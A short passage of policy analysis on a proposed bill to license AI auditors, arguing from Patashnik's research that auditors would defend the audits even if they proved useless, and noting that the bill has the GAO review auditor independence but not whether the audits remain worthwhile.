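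Patashnik's research suggests that a measure can also last if it creates a group that depends on it. Licensed auditors would be such a group, since they would earn their living from the rules. But they would have the same reason to defend the audits even if the audits turned out to be useless. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry. The sponsors' summary does not mention any review of whether the audits were still worthwhile.
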